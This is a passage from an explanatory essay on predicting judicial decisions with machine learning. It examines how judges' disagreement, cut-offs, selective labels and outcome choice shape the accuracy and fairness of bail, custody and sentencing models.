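Zambrano describes two studies that used judges' names to predict outcomes. Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025), in *When Fairness Isn't Statistical*, predicted asylum decisions and found that the judge's identity and the hearing date mattered more to their model than the grounds of persecution or the applicant's credibility. When they kept only six judges, three who granted very often and three who granted rarely or never, the model's score rose from 89.8% to 93.8%. This rise was expected because they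 had picked the judges whose names reveal most about the outcome. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020) predicted violations at the European Court of Human Rights from only the surnames of the judges on the panel and were right 65% of the time. Those surnames also reveal which country the applicant is suing, because the judge elected for that country normally sits on the panel. Some countries violate the convention far more often than others, so a judge's name can stand in for the facts of the case, and the result is weaker evidence of the judges' influence than Zambrano takes it to be.

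### What a cut-off does to disagreement

A system can turn these probabilities into decisions in different ways, and the choice determines what happens to the judges' disagreement.

One option is to draw lots, so that a defendant whose predicted probability of release is 60% is released six times in ten. (Language models usually work somewhat like this. They draw each word at random from the predicted probabilities, so they can answer the same question differently each time.) Two defendants with identical files would then get different answers with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%, the same as if a clerk had sent them to two randomly chosen judges from a bench on which six in ten would release. Differences between groups also stay the same size.

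Most systems use a cut-off to turn the predicted chance of release into a decision. Suppose ten judges are equally likely to hear any case, and defendants in groups A and B have cases that are alike in every way that matters. Six of the judges would release a defendant from group A, and four would release one from group B. A model trained on all their rulings predicts a 60% chance of release for group A and 40% for group B. With a cut-off at 50%, the system releases everyone in group A and nobody in group B, which widens the gap from 20 percentage points to 100.

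The same cut-off removes the gap when both probabilities lie above 50%. If nine of ten judges would release a defendant from A and seven would release one from B, the difference is still 20 points, but the system releases everyone.

In a third case, the data include neither the group nor anything that reveals it. Suppose the judges again split six and four, and group A makes up 60% of the cases. The model can learn only the overall release rate, 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, so the system releases everyone.

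| | The judges release | A 50% cut-off releases |
|---|---|---|
| Six judges release A, four release B | 60% of A, 40% of B | All of A, none of B |
| Nine release A, seven release B | 90% of A, 70% of B | Everyone |
| Six and four, with no trace of the group in the data | 60% of A, 40% of B | Everyone |
| Two courts, with postcode in the data | 80% in the north, 20% in the south | All in the north, none in the south |

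Hiding the group made the system treat everyone the same, but whether it released or detained them depended on the mix of cases. If A made up 40% of the cases instead of 60%, the overall release rate would be 48% and the system would detain everyone, even though no judge had changed their mind about anyone. The mix matters in the same way for the two courts if the postcode is missing. The system releases everyone when the northern court hears 60% of the cases, because the average release rate is 56%, and detains everyone when the southern court hears 60%, because the average is then 44%.

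Releasing a fixed share of defendants in rank order, as Kleinberg and colleagues do, prevents such swings in the total but doesn't protect group B. If the model can identify the groups, it ranks everyone in A above everyone in B, so a system that releases the same share of defendants as the judges did, 52%, will release about 87% of A and still nobody from B.

With a 50% cut-off, the system in effect decides every case as the majority of the judges would, weighted by caseload. If only four of the ten judges act on a prejudice, it disappears from the system's decisions. If six act on it, the system applies it to every defendant, including the 40% who would have come before one of the other judges. A model can therefore remove a bias or magnify it without any fault in the training, depending on which side of the cut-off the bench's average falls. The rate at which judges agree on ordinary cases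 is little help in predicting which will happen, because a bench split six to four agrees as often as one split four to six.

A model that predicts sentences in months needs no cut-off, so it tends to reproduce differences between groups at roughly their original size. Its predictions still depend on how its errors are measured. A model that minimizes squared errors learns the judges' average sentence, and one that minimizes absolute errors learns the median. Some researchers minimize the squared difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual sentences, which leads to the geometric mean. If half the judges would give a defendant 6 months and the other half 24, the model predicts 15 months with squared errors and 12 with squared logarithmic differences. A choice made for technical convenience can therefore shorten the predicted sentence by three months.

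### How a model can outperform the judge it imitates

A model trained on judges' rulings can be more accurate than any of the judges, as the invented bench of three in the previous section shows. Their sentences had a mean squared error of 39, of which 9 came from bias and 30 from noise. A pooled model that learned the bench's average in each case would give sentences of 15, 27 and 39 months. Averaging removes the judges' noise but not their shared bias, so each of these sentences is three months too long and the model's mean squared error is 9. Judges A and B each have an error of 15 and Judge C has 87, so the model is more accurate than all three.

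A model trained only on Judge C's rulings (a *judge-specific model*) has less to gain, because it learns C's lasting severity and settled dislikes. It leaves out only the variation that C could not repeat, such as the effect of a bad morning.

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested this idea in *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), with clinicians in place of judges. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had judged from personality-test scores whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula, a weighted sum of the test scores, that reproduced the psychologist's judgments as closely as possible. The psychologists' judgments had an average correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, and the formulas' predictions had an average correlation of 0.31.

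The gain is small, and little of it comes from the psychologists' expertise. In *Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes and Corrigan (1974) tested other formulas on the same patients. Weights that were random except for having the correct sign scored 0.30, and equal weights scored 0.34. Nearly any sensible rule, applied consistently, did as well as an expert who applied a better rule inconsistently.

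An equation that psychologists have used since the 1960s, the lens model equation, shows when to expect such a result. It gives a judge's accuracy *r*, the correlation between the judgments and the truth, as

*r* = *G* *R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Here *R*ₛ measures how closely a formula can reproduce the judge's rulings, *R*ₑ how closely the best formula can reproduce the truth, and *G* how well those two formulas agree. *C* is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge departs from the usual pattern for good reasons, such as something a witness said that is not in the data. The accuracy of the formula that imitates the judge is *G* *R*ₑ. If *C* is zero, the judge's accuracy is the formula's multiplied by *R*ₛ, and since nobody is perfectly predictable, the formula is always more accurate. If *G* *R*ₑ = 0.5, *R*ₑ = 0.6 and *R*ₛ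 = 0.8, the judge's accuracy is 0.4 plus 0.48 times *C*, which is higher than the formula's only if *C* is above about 0.21.

*Determinants of Linear Judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2008) collected values for the terms of this equation from 249 tasks in 86 articles covering about five decades. On average, the formulas outperformed the people they imitated. Most of these tasks were much simpler than a trial, and the experimenters often gave people the same facts as the formula, which tends to keep *C* small. *C* could be larger in court, where judges know things that aren't in the database.

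Kleinberg and colleagues' bail data allow a real-world test. They used their model of the judges' rulings to rank defendants by how likely a judge was to detain them, and asked what would happen if the court followed that ranking. This "predicted judge" was much better than the actual judges at deciding who could safely go home, although it was trained only on their rulings. So when the judges departed from their usual pattern, the influences behind those departures (a mood, or the defendant's appearance) misled them more often than they informed them. In the equation, *C* was too small to make up for the noise. Because the model pooled many judges, the gain came from averaging out differences between judges as well as smoothing each judge's own inconsistency.

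*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that in the same data, stricter judges jail extra people from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just the riskiest of those whom more lenient judges would release. The review suggests that judges give too much weight to whatever is most noticeable, and that greater consistency is one way automated tools might help.

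None of this corrects a bias that the judge applies most of the time. Suppose a certain kind of defendant should be released, and a judge releases 70% of them. A model of that judge with a 50% cut-off releases them all and is always right. If the judge instead releases 30%, the model detains them all, including those the judge would have released. Inconsistency is more useful in models trained on later events. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) shows that inconsistent decisions give those models evidence that can correct a bias, which a model trained on rulings doesn't have.

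### A test on French custody judges

If judges have different settled habits, a model trained on one judge's rulings should predict that judge better than a model trained on all the judges' rulings, but do worse on other judges' cases. Manchanda and colleagues found that models trained on one Houston magistrate's rulings did worse on other magistrates' cases. Zambrano tested both predictions on the rulings of French appeal courts in custody disputes.

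In France, using judges' names to analyse or predict their practices is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, so Zambrano first replaced the names with seven-letter dictionary words. Zambrano then trained a separate model for each of the thirteen presiding judges who had issued at least 300 rulings, using between roughly 250 and 660 rulings per model, and a pooled model on about 9,600 rulings by everyone else. The models used features that a language model had extracted from the judgments: what each parent asked for, what the child wanted, any history of violence or addiction, and practical matters such as housing and distance from school.

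Zambrano scored the models by F1. For each outcome (mother, father or shared custody), F1 combines the share of the model's predictions that were right with the share of actual instances it found. Zambrano averaged the three scores without weighting them, so shared custody (10% of the rulings) counts as much as custody to the mother (67%). The best judge-specific model scored 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the best pooled model. Zambrano concludes that predicting an outcome depends partly on learning how the particular judge decides.

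Those two figures come from different cases. The 92.85% is for one judge, "Orillon", and a test set of 63 rulings, of which the model got 60 right. Only seven of the 63 were shared custody, and those seven determine a third of the score. In a second run, Zambrano changed how often each outcome appeared in the training data, and the same method got 57 right and scored 86.54%. The 82.63% comes from a different training method and 2,376 rulings by other judges. Orillon's cases were also easier. In the second run, a pooled model of the same type scored 81.38% on its own test set and 88.59% on Orillon's cases, higher than the 86.54% from Orillon's own model.

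Zambrano also reports what both kinds of model scored on the same cases, which is a much fairer comparison. With three training methods and thirteen judges, there are 39 such pairs:

| Training method | Judge-specific model ahead | Average advantage in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 13 of 13 judges | About 5 points |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 9 of 13 | About 3 points |
| Support vector classifier | 9 of 13 | About 6 points |

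The judge-specific models win 31 of the 39 comparisons, by a little under five points on average. That is half the headline gap, but still notable given how few rulings they were trained on.

Part of this advantage may come from having siblings in both the training and test sets. Each child gets a separate ruling, and Orillon's 311 rulings came from only 154 families. Zambrano set aside 20% of each judge's rulings for testing and does not mention keeping siblings together. If one child was in the training set and a sibling was in the test set, the judge-specific model had been trained on nearly the same case and its ruling. The pooled model was trained on other judges' rulings, so it did not have this help with the thirteen judges' cases. Splitting the data by family would show how much of the five-point advantage remains.

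It is also unclear how much of what a judge-specific model learns comes from the judge. French appeal courts normally sit in panels of three, and Zambrano attributed each ruling to the presiding judge, so the rulings also reflect the colleagues' votes. Eleven of the thirteen judges sat in a single city throughout, and the listed features do not include the court, so their models could have learned the habits of the local court or bar, or something about the families who live there. Three of the judges sat in Caen, one of them for only part of the period. When Zambrano tested the random forests of these three on each other's cases, four of the six combinations beat the pooled model, which suggests that some of the "judge" effect comes from the court. This evidence is weak, because two of the three models also did well on the cases of judges from elsewhere.

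The facts used to train a model may reflect how the judge describes a case. Zambrano chose features that the parties would know before the ruling, but the language model extracted them from the judge's account in the finished judgment. One of the features is whether each parent is fit to raise a child, which is close to the question before the court. A judge-specific model can also learn that a particular judge mentions housing only when it will count against someone. The model would then predict that judge's rulings well from how the judge writes, but would be little use to a lawyer before the hearing.

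The other half of the pattern, that models should do worse on other judges' cases, holds on average, but there are many exceptions. For seven of the thirteen judges, at least one random forest trained on a different judge's rulings scored higher than the judge's own model. The model of "Faubers", who sat in Besançon in eastern France, scored 92.14% on the cases of "Kochias", who sat on the island of Réunion in the Indian Ocean, while Kochias's own model scored 84.68%. Some of these exceptions will be due to chance, since each judge's model was compared with twelve others and the test sets were small. Still, they are hard to reconcile with Zambrano's claim that the patterns do not transfer between judges.

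The judges also had much in common. French courts may rule only on what the parties ask for, and the parents' requests and the child's wishes were the most important features for every judge. Removing them cut the pooled random forest's score from 79% to 61%, while removing violence, addiction and other behaviour made almost no difference. The weight given to practical matters varied more between the judges' models, from 9% to 31% of the total. So a pooled model can learn most of what these judges do, and ignoring who decided makes it only modestly worse.

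Some judges were harder to predict than others, and Chen argues that this is a fairness problem of its own. Two judges might grant the same share of cases for the same reasons, but one might be much less predictable. Chen suggests that a judge who is hard to predict may be indifferent between the outcomes, which leaves more room for irrelevant influences. The French results show that such a diagnosis would be fragile. In the first run, the random forest for "Hauynes" predicted 79% of rulings correctly, the lowest score of all. In the second, it predicted 89% correctly, one of the highest scores. The judge's rulings were the same both times, and only the balance of outcomes in the training data had changed. A judge may also be hard to predict because they relied on facts missing from the data, as Houston's magistrates did.

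### Virtual judges in China

*Equality before the Law* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) uses models to measure disagreement between whole regions. Chinese criminal law is supposed to apply uniformly across the country. To test this, the researchers trained a separate "virtual judge" on the sentences from each of seven provinces and gave all seven models the same cases. For each case, they rescaled the seven predicted prison terms to make different crimes comparable, then took their standard deviation. Their inconsistency score is the average of these standard deviations over all test cases. They did the same with two models, one trained on cases with male defendants and the other on cases with female defendants.

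To test the score on differences of a known size, Wang and colleagues made several copies of one set of cases, kept the facts the same, and multiplied the sentences in each copy by a different factor. With a difference of 0.2 and two copies, for example, the sentences were on average 20% shorter in one copy and 20% longer in the other. The score rose with the size of the difference, with correlations above 0.94, and the researchers conclude that it is reliable.

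A high correlation shows that the score moves in the right direction. It does not show that a score of zero means no inconsistency, and here it doesn't. Even when all the copies had identical sentences, the separately trained models disagreed with each other:

| | Theft | Intentional injury |
|---|---|---|
| Seven identical copies | 0.325 | 0.228 |
| Seven provinces | 0.376 | 0.274 |
| Two identical copies | 0.200 | 0.153 |
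| Male and female defendants | 0.220 | 0.163 |

For these two crimes, most of the measured inconsistency would appear even if the courts were perfectly consistent. The scores for men and women are within the normal variation of the scores for identical copies, so they aren't evidence of a difference in sentencing, though they don't rule out a small one. Wang and colleagues also find that gender matters much less than region, but they compare two models for gender with seven for region, and the table shows that seven models produce a higher score than two even when there is no difference to detect. The scores for the provinces are about the same as those produced by a planted difference of 30% in either direction. Smaller differences have little effect on the score. With seven copies of the theft cases, a planted difference of 20% raised it only from 0.325 to 0.334.

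Another of their checks gives stronger evidence of regional differences. They randomly split one province's cases into seven parts and trained a model on each. For traffic offences, these models scored 0.127, compared with 0.553 for the seven provinces' models. For "picking quarrels", a broad public-order offence, the scores were 0.145 and 0.698. Gaps of that size are unlikely to be an accident of training, but they may reflect differences between the provinces' cases as well as between their judges, because a model trained on minor scuffles may predict poorly on serious ones.

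Wang and colleagues then changed how they trained the models. Originally, each province's model learned separately to read the case descriptions and predict the sentence. In the new version, all seven models shared one reading component, trained on every province's cases, and only the final step from the description to the sentence was separate. For theft, the score dropped from 0.376 to 0.056, although the sentences in the data had not changed, and the average prediction error fell from 6.74 months to 5.18. Much of the original disagreement between the virtual judges must therefore have come from seven models each learning to read from too few cases. When Wang and colleagues also trained the shared component to hide which province a case came from, the average error rose to 7.40 months. That fits the example of the two courts, where a model that could not use the postcode predicted the rulings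 less well.

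## Whether a past ruling can count as the correct answer

Zambrano's F1 scores and the prediction errors of the Chinese virtual judges measure how closely a model matches the rulings in the record. Developers sometimes take a close match as a sign that a system could do the judge's job. They argue that the law entrusts these cases to judges, so it could also entrust them to a system that gives a judge's answer in most of them.

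A past ruling can count as the correct answer only if the judge ruled correctly. When two judges rule differently on identical facts, either at least one of them is wrong or the law allows both answers. A model's accuracy cannot show which is true, because it measures only how often the model's predictions match the rulings.

### How disagreement limits accuracy

Suppose a court hears 1,000 defendants of three types, and chance determines which judge hears each one:

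| Type of case | Defendants | Judges who would release | Majority's answer | Rulings it matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly favourable | 500 | 90% | Release | 450 |
| Contested | 300 | 60% | Release | 180 |
| Clearly unfavourable | 200 | 20% | Detain | 160 |

A system that is not given the judge's identity is most accurate when it gives the majority's answer for each type. It then matches 790 of the 1,000 rulings, and no amount of extra data would raise its accuracy above 79%. In general, if a share *p* of the judges would release a defendant, the best attainable accuracy for that case is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. The best attainable accuracy for the court is the average of these values over all its cases.

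Suppose the majority is right about the two clear types. The system then decides every case correctly if the 300 contested defendants ought to go home, decides all 300 incorrectly if they ought to stay in jail, and makes no legal error if the law permits either answer. Its accuracy, measured against the rulings, is 79% whichever is true. A rival system that detained the contested defendants would match only 730 rulings, but it would make no mistakes if jail was the right answer for them. A developer who chose the system with the higher accuracy would then have picked the one that wrongly frees 300 people.

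Disagreement also makes it easy for a system to beat humans on this measure. Two judges drawn at random from this bench would agree in about 70% of cases, so the system predicts a judge's ruling better than a colleague's ruling does. This requires no legal skill, because on any divided bench the majority's answer matches at least as many rulings as a randomly chosen judge's answer.

Auerbach and Sobel's preferred estimate of 78.2% agreement between asylum judges suggests a limit on how accurately a system can predict rulings in real courts without the judge's name. If the judges split seven to one on every case, which produces about that much agreement, a system that always gave the majority's answer would match 87.5% of the rulings. If they were unanimous in some cases and evenly divided in the rest, the best possible system would match only 78.2%. Other patterns fall in between. A score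 well above 88% in those courts should therefore be treated as suspect. The system may have identified the judge from other features, or its inputs may come from judgments that the court wrote after deciding, a flaw in much of the work that Medvedeva and McBride surveyed.

Nor does a high ceiling mean that the rulings are right, since a bias that all the judges share causes no disagreement.

How well an automated system appears to perform can depend on whether past rulings are treated as the correct answers. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier study. Versions of the case varied in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, while the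 judges showed the opposite pattern. GPT-4o performed badly if the judges' rulings are the correct answers, but someone who thinks precedent should settle an appeal would say that the judges performed badly.

### Labels that describe instead of judge

A developer who distrusts rulings could instead have people label the facts and a program apply the rule, since many legal rules depend on facts. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this gives the same answers as asking people directly whether someone broke the rule.

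The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. For each code, the researchers recruited participants online to label 2,000 pictures or short texts. Twenty people per item marked which of the three features were present without seeing the code, and the researchers counted a violation if a participant marked any of them. Another twenty read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

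Describing an item and judging directly whether it breaks a rule should logically give the same result, but the group that judged directly found fewer violations. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups' answers differed by a statistically significant amount for 37.8% of the meals, and for about 63% of the meals on which the describers often disagreed with each other.

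Balagopalan and colleagues checked several other explanations. Telling the describers the setting did not close the gap, even though an outfit can be revealing for an office and ordinary for a party. The order in which participants judged the violation and the features made no difference, and neither did asking about compliance instead of violation. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. Calling a medium-sized dog "large" is at worst a poor description, but calling it a violation could lead to the owner losing their home.

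Models trained on the two sets of labels differed in the same way. Those trained on descriptions reported more violations than people did, and wrongly flagged more of the items that people had judged not to be violations. Training on descriptions reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding at least half of the data.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the people who judged violations directly, so the experiment does not prove that the harsher labels were wrong. A strict lawyer might say those people failed to apply a clear rule. The participants were also online workers applying invented codes, not judges deciding on a person's liberty. Still, the finding counts against using the harsher labels in place of rulings. Judges may rule inconsistently, but they at least decide the same question the system will have to decide. Balagopalan and colleagues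 recommend collecting new judgments under conditions designed to limit bias, which they admit would cost far more than reusing old records.

### Predicting what the defendant does

Another possible label in a bail case is whether a released defendant later comes to court. This outcome can show that a ruling rested on a bad prediction, regardless of how other judges would have ruled. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore used their model of missed court dates, not their model of rulings, to simulate a policy of releasing people in order of predicted risk.

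The simulated policy reduced missed court dates by about 25% while jailing the same share of defendants as the city's judges did. Alternatively, the city could have jailed about 42% fewer people with no increase in missed dates. Kleinberg and colleagues also report reductions in every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, and find that a court could achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities. These effects are large, but no court had tried the policy, and simulating it requires knowing how the detained defendants would have behaved if released.

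Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date if released. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because the judge's decision determines whether the outcome label exists. The missing labels matter because judges also see the defendant and may respond to things the database doesn't record. Missing labels would be harmless if judges detained people at random or used only facts in the database.

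Suppose 100 defendants have identical rows in a court's database. Fifty came to the hearing with a relative ready to take them home, and 10% of these would miss their court date if released. The other fifty came alone, and 40% of them would. The database doesn't record whether a relative came, but the judges notice and release only the first fifty. A model trained on those fifty predicts a 10% risk for anyone with this row. If the court followed the model and released the other fifty, it would expect five of them to miss their court date, but twenty would.

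One response is to guess the missing labels. De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed a method for this, described in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023). If many decision-makers consistently reject a certain kind of case, the method assumes that the outcome would have been bad. This may often be true, but it again treats a unanimous ruling as the correct answer, so a prejudice shared by all the judges would enter the outcome label too.

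### What lenient judges reveal

Disagreement between judges offers a better solution. If courts assign cases at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, and the lenient judges release some whom the strict judges would have detained. How those defendants behave after release shows what the strict judges prevented by detaining similar people.

Kleinberg and colleagues used this in a comparison that works as follows, with invented numbers. Out of every 100 defendants, the lenient judges release 90, of whom 18 miss their court date. The strict judges release 75 out of a similar 100, and 12 miss theirs. The researcher takes the lenient judges' 90, ranks them by the model's predicted risk, and removes the riskiest 15. That leaves 75, the same number as the strict judges released. Every one of the 75 actually went home, so the researcher can simply count how many missed court:

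| Who goes home, out of 100 | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges' choice | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judges' choice | 75 | 12 |
| Lenient judges' choice, minus the model's riskiest 15 | 75 | 9 |

Both the strict judges and the model jailed 15 more people than the lenient judges did. Those extra detentions prevented six missed court dates under the strict judges and nine under the model. The comparison required no guess about what anyone in jail would have done. The lenient judges made the first ten detentions in the model's version, so whatever they noticed in court still affects the result.

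For the same reason, the comparison tests lenient judges combined with a model, not a model alone. It can't show what would happen if the model released people whom even the lenient judges detained. The 25% and 42% figures include such releases, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to use the conduct of released defendants with similar records to estimate what these people would have done. Their broader claim therefore needs a stronger assumption than the comparison between judges does.

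A strict judge might also object that missed court dates are not the only concern. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that judges may care particularly about violent crime or racial inequality, in which case a ruling that looks like a poor prediction could be a good decision for another reason. Their results for violent crime and racial disparities therefore matter as much as their main results.

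In later work on the same city's courts, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges make "systematic prediction mistakes about misconduct risk given defendant characteristics", according to the legal news service Courthouse News. Because this figure is a minimum, the remaining judges may also make such mistakes.

### The assigned judge as an instrument

Researchers can test an existing model by comparing lenient and strict judges, and Chen and colleagues use the same disagreement to train one. They treat the assigned judge as an *instrument*, the statistical term for something that affects whether the outcome label exists but has no connection with the outcome itself.

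The judge is a valid instrument if three conditions hold. Judges must differ in how readily they release people with the same recorded facts, or the assignment would provide no information. The assignment must be unrelated to the defendants' hidden characteristics, as it is when a court draws judges by lot. The judge must affect the recorded outcome only by deciding whether to release the defendant. This last condition may fail in a real court, although Chen and colleagues regard it as automatic. If lenient judges also set different bail amounts or order more supervision, those terms may change how the people they release behave.

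The method also requires every type of defendant to have some chance of release. If no judge would ever release a certain type, disagreement among judges provides no information about that type's conduct.

Even when all of this holds, the data do not generally give an exact answer. Let *D* be 1 if the judge releases the defendant, *Y* be 1 if the defendant then misses court, and *Z* be a number that identifies the judge. Chen and colleagues show that under one further condition, the risk for *all* defendants with features *x*, including those in jail, is

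P(would miss court | *x*) = Cov(*DY*, *Z* | *x*) / Cov(*D*, *Z* | *x*)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. With only two judges, this is the difference in their missed dates divided by the difference in their releases. The further condition is that hidden facts which predict the defendant's conduct must not also change how differently the judges would treat that defendant. This is true, for instance, if the database records everything that predicts conduct, or if a hidden fact raises or lowers every judge's probability of release by the same amount.

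Suppose that in the previous example each judge's 100 defendants have identical rows. The lenient judge had 18 missed dates from 90 releases and the strict judge had 12 from 75, so the formula gives 6/15, or 40%, which is impossible. The lenient judge detained only ten people, and even if all ten would have missed court, the total would be 28 out of 100. The formula fails because the strict judge was good at spotting risk. The 15 people whom only the lenient judge released were much riskier than average, but the formula applies their rate to everyone. If the strict judge had chosen no better than chance and had 15 missed dates from 75 releases, the formula would have given 3/15, or 20%, which matches the rate among each judge's released defendants.

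Chen and colleagues think this further condition will often fail, so they also calculate a range for the true risk without it. The lenient judge's cases put the risk between 18% (if none of the ten jailed defendants would have missed court) and 28% (if all of them would have). The strict judge's cases put it between 12% and 37%. Because both judges were randomly assigned the same mixture of defendants, the true risk must lie in both ranges, which here means between 18% and 28%. With many judges, the method takes the highest of their lower limits and the lowest of their upper limits. If one judge released everybody, the true risk would be known exactly, because every defendant's outcome would be observed.

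Chen and colleagues then train a classifier to minimise the worst error that these ranges allow. A type of case with a risk between 18% and 28% gets the label "will return" and a weight of 0.64. A type with a range of 40% to 70% gets the label "will miss court", but a weight of only 0.2 because the data barely favour that label. Training therefore gives the most weight to types of case where the judges' records leave little doubt.

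They tested their methods on 10,459 home loans where the borrowers' repayment was known. They simulated ten loan officers, assigned each application to one at random, and hid the repayment record whenever that officer refused the loan. Their methods improved on training with the visible records alone, and the improvement grew as hidden facts influenced the officers more. The version that uses ranges did better than the exact formula even in the simulation that satisfied the formula's extra condition, perhaps because a ratio of two covariances is hard to estimate accurately. These results are encouraging, but the test was artificial because the simulated officers followed equations the researchers wrote. The dataset also contained only approved loans, so even the full repayment records covered only people whom a lender had already selected.

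### When a biased decision-maker produces a favourable model

When a system is trained to predict rulings, a bias against a group passes into it, subject to the effects of averaging and cut-offs, but the bias can have the opposite effect when the label is a later outcome. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) demonstrates this for police searches. In the paper's model, an officer estimates the chance that a pedestrian is carrying contraband, partly from behaviour that no database records, and searches anyone above a threshold, which a biased officer sets lower for Black pedestrians.

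Suppose that half of the Black pedestrians with certain recorded facts behave suspiciously, and 40% of these carry contraband. The other half behave normally, and 10% of them carry it. The true rate for the whole group is 25%. Impartial officers search only those who behave suspiciously, while biased officers search everyone. A model trained on the records would then predict one of the following rates, depending on its label:

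| Label | Whose records | Impartial officers | Biased officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search found contraband | People searched | 40% | 25% |
| The officer made a search | Everyone | 50% | 100% |
| The officer made a search and found contraband | Everyone | 20% | 25% |

If the label is the search decision, bias makes the group look worse. The same happens if the developer counts everyone the police did not search as carrying nothing. But if the label is the result of the search and the training data include only people the officers searched, bias makes the group look better, because it adds many harmless people from that group to the data. Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*. White pedestrians who behave the same way, and whom the officers treat impartially, would still get a prediction of 40%.

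It also occurs when bias leads to fewer labels, as in bail. In the example of 100 defendants with identical rows, half brought a relative. If judges release all the white defendants, the model learns their true risk, 25%. If judges release Black defendants only when they bring a relative, the model learns a risk of 10% for Black defendants and recommends releasing them more readily. The prediction is less accurate, but the error favours the people whom the judges treated unfairly.

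Rambachan and Roth illustrated the effect with New York's "stop, question and frisk" records for 2008 to 2013, which contain over four million stops and more than 350,000 searches. They kept only the searches, whose results were known, and treated the officers' stated reasons as the hidden information. Then they treated half of the searches as if they had not happened, using thresholds that were increasingly biased against Black pedestrians, and trained models on the rest. As the bias grew, the model of search results placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while the other two models placed more there.

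The simulation confirms the mathematics, but it uses exactly the form of bias that the theory assumes. The reversal requires officers to report honestly what they find, and it would not follow if some officers planted or ignored evidence. It may also disappear if the developer removes race from the features and the remaining features do not reveal it. Even when the reversal occurs, more bias in the decisions only makes the model more favourable to the group than less bias would, and the model may still treat the group unfairly.

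### Comparing defendants who would behave the same way

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, tested an outcome model for New York bail for racial discrimination. They trained boosted trees of the kind Kleinberg and colleagues used, without race as an input, to predict whether a released defendant would miss court or face a new arrest. Their sample had 595,186 cases and 268 judges. When they set the cut-off to release 73% of defendants, as the judges had, the model recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants, compared with a gap of 7.2 points in the judges' own decisions.

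A gap in release rates could reflect a real difference in conduct, so Arnold and colleagues define discrimination as a gap between white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. Measuring that gap is hard because of selective labels, since misconduct is observed only among released defendants. Differences between judges again provide a solution. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the true rate for the whole population. No such judge exists, so the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released, separately by race, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They estimated a misconduct risk of 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants.

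They extended a similar trend to estimate the share of defendants who would misbehave but whom the algorithm would release, which came to 22.6% of all white defendants and 21.3% of all Black defendants. Dividing by the share of each group that would misbehave shows that the algorithm would release about 65% of the white defendants who would misbehave, but only 49% of the Black defendants. Among defendants who would not misbehave, the racial gap was much smaller and was statistically detectable only when the algorithm released fewer people overall. Averaged over both kinds of defendant, the gap is 7.9 points, roughly three-quarters of the 10.4.

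Whether that is unfair treatment depends on the definition. A court does not know at the hearing who will misbehave. If one group has a higher average risk, a model that estimates everyone's risk correctly will usually recommend releasing a smaller share of that group, even among people who go on to behave the same way. Arnold and colleagues also estimate that among defendants who get the same recommendation, white defendants misbehave less often than Black defendants, so by that measure the algorithm is harder on white defendants. The 7.9-point gap is therefore strong evidence that leaving out race does not produce equal treatment of people who behave the same way, and weaker evidence that the algorithm overestimates Black defendants' risk.

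Selective labels mattered little for this measurement. An uncorrected estimate from released defendants alone was only 1.2 points lower. The correction made more difference to the predictions. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), by the same economists, studied simpler models that add up weighted features. A conventional model of this kind gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 points higher than those of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Much of this gap arose because Black defendants had more prior felony convictions than white defendants who would behave the same way, which could reflect past bias in policing and prosecution.

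To remedy this, Arnold and colleagues estimate the racial difference in each feature among people with the same potential conduct, again by extending trends across judges, and subtract it before training. This removed the gap in scores. Correcting for the missing outcomes also reduced the mean squared error by 12.1% compared with the conventional model. However, the subtraction uses each defendant's race explicitly, and they warn that American law may treat this as discrimination in itself.

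### Choosing an outcome, and cases without one

An outcome label replaces the judge's opinion in the training data with that of whoever chose the outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues counted missed court dates, while Arnold and colleagues, studying the same city in the same years, also counted new arrests. If New York judges may consider only the risk of flight, as Rambachan and Ludwig hold, a model trained on arrests penalises defendants for a risk that the judge should ignore. Arrests also depend on where the police patrol and whom they stop, so biased policing can make one group's recorded conduct look worse. Comparing judges cannot remove this bias, because it is in the label itself.

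The model also cannot determine how many people a court should jail to prevent one missed court date. Two judges who agree completely about a defendant's risk may still disagree about whether to choose 25% fewer missed dates or 42% fewer people in jail, because that choice weighs public order against liberty.

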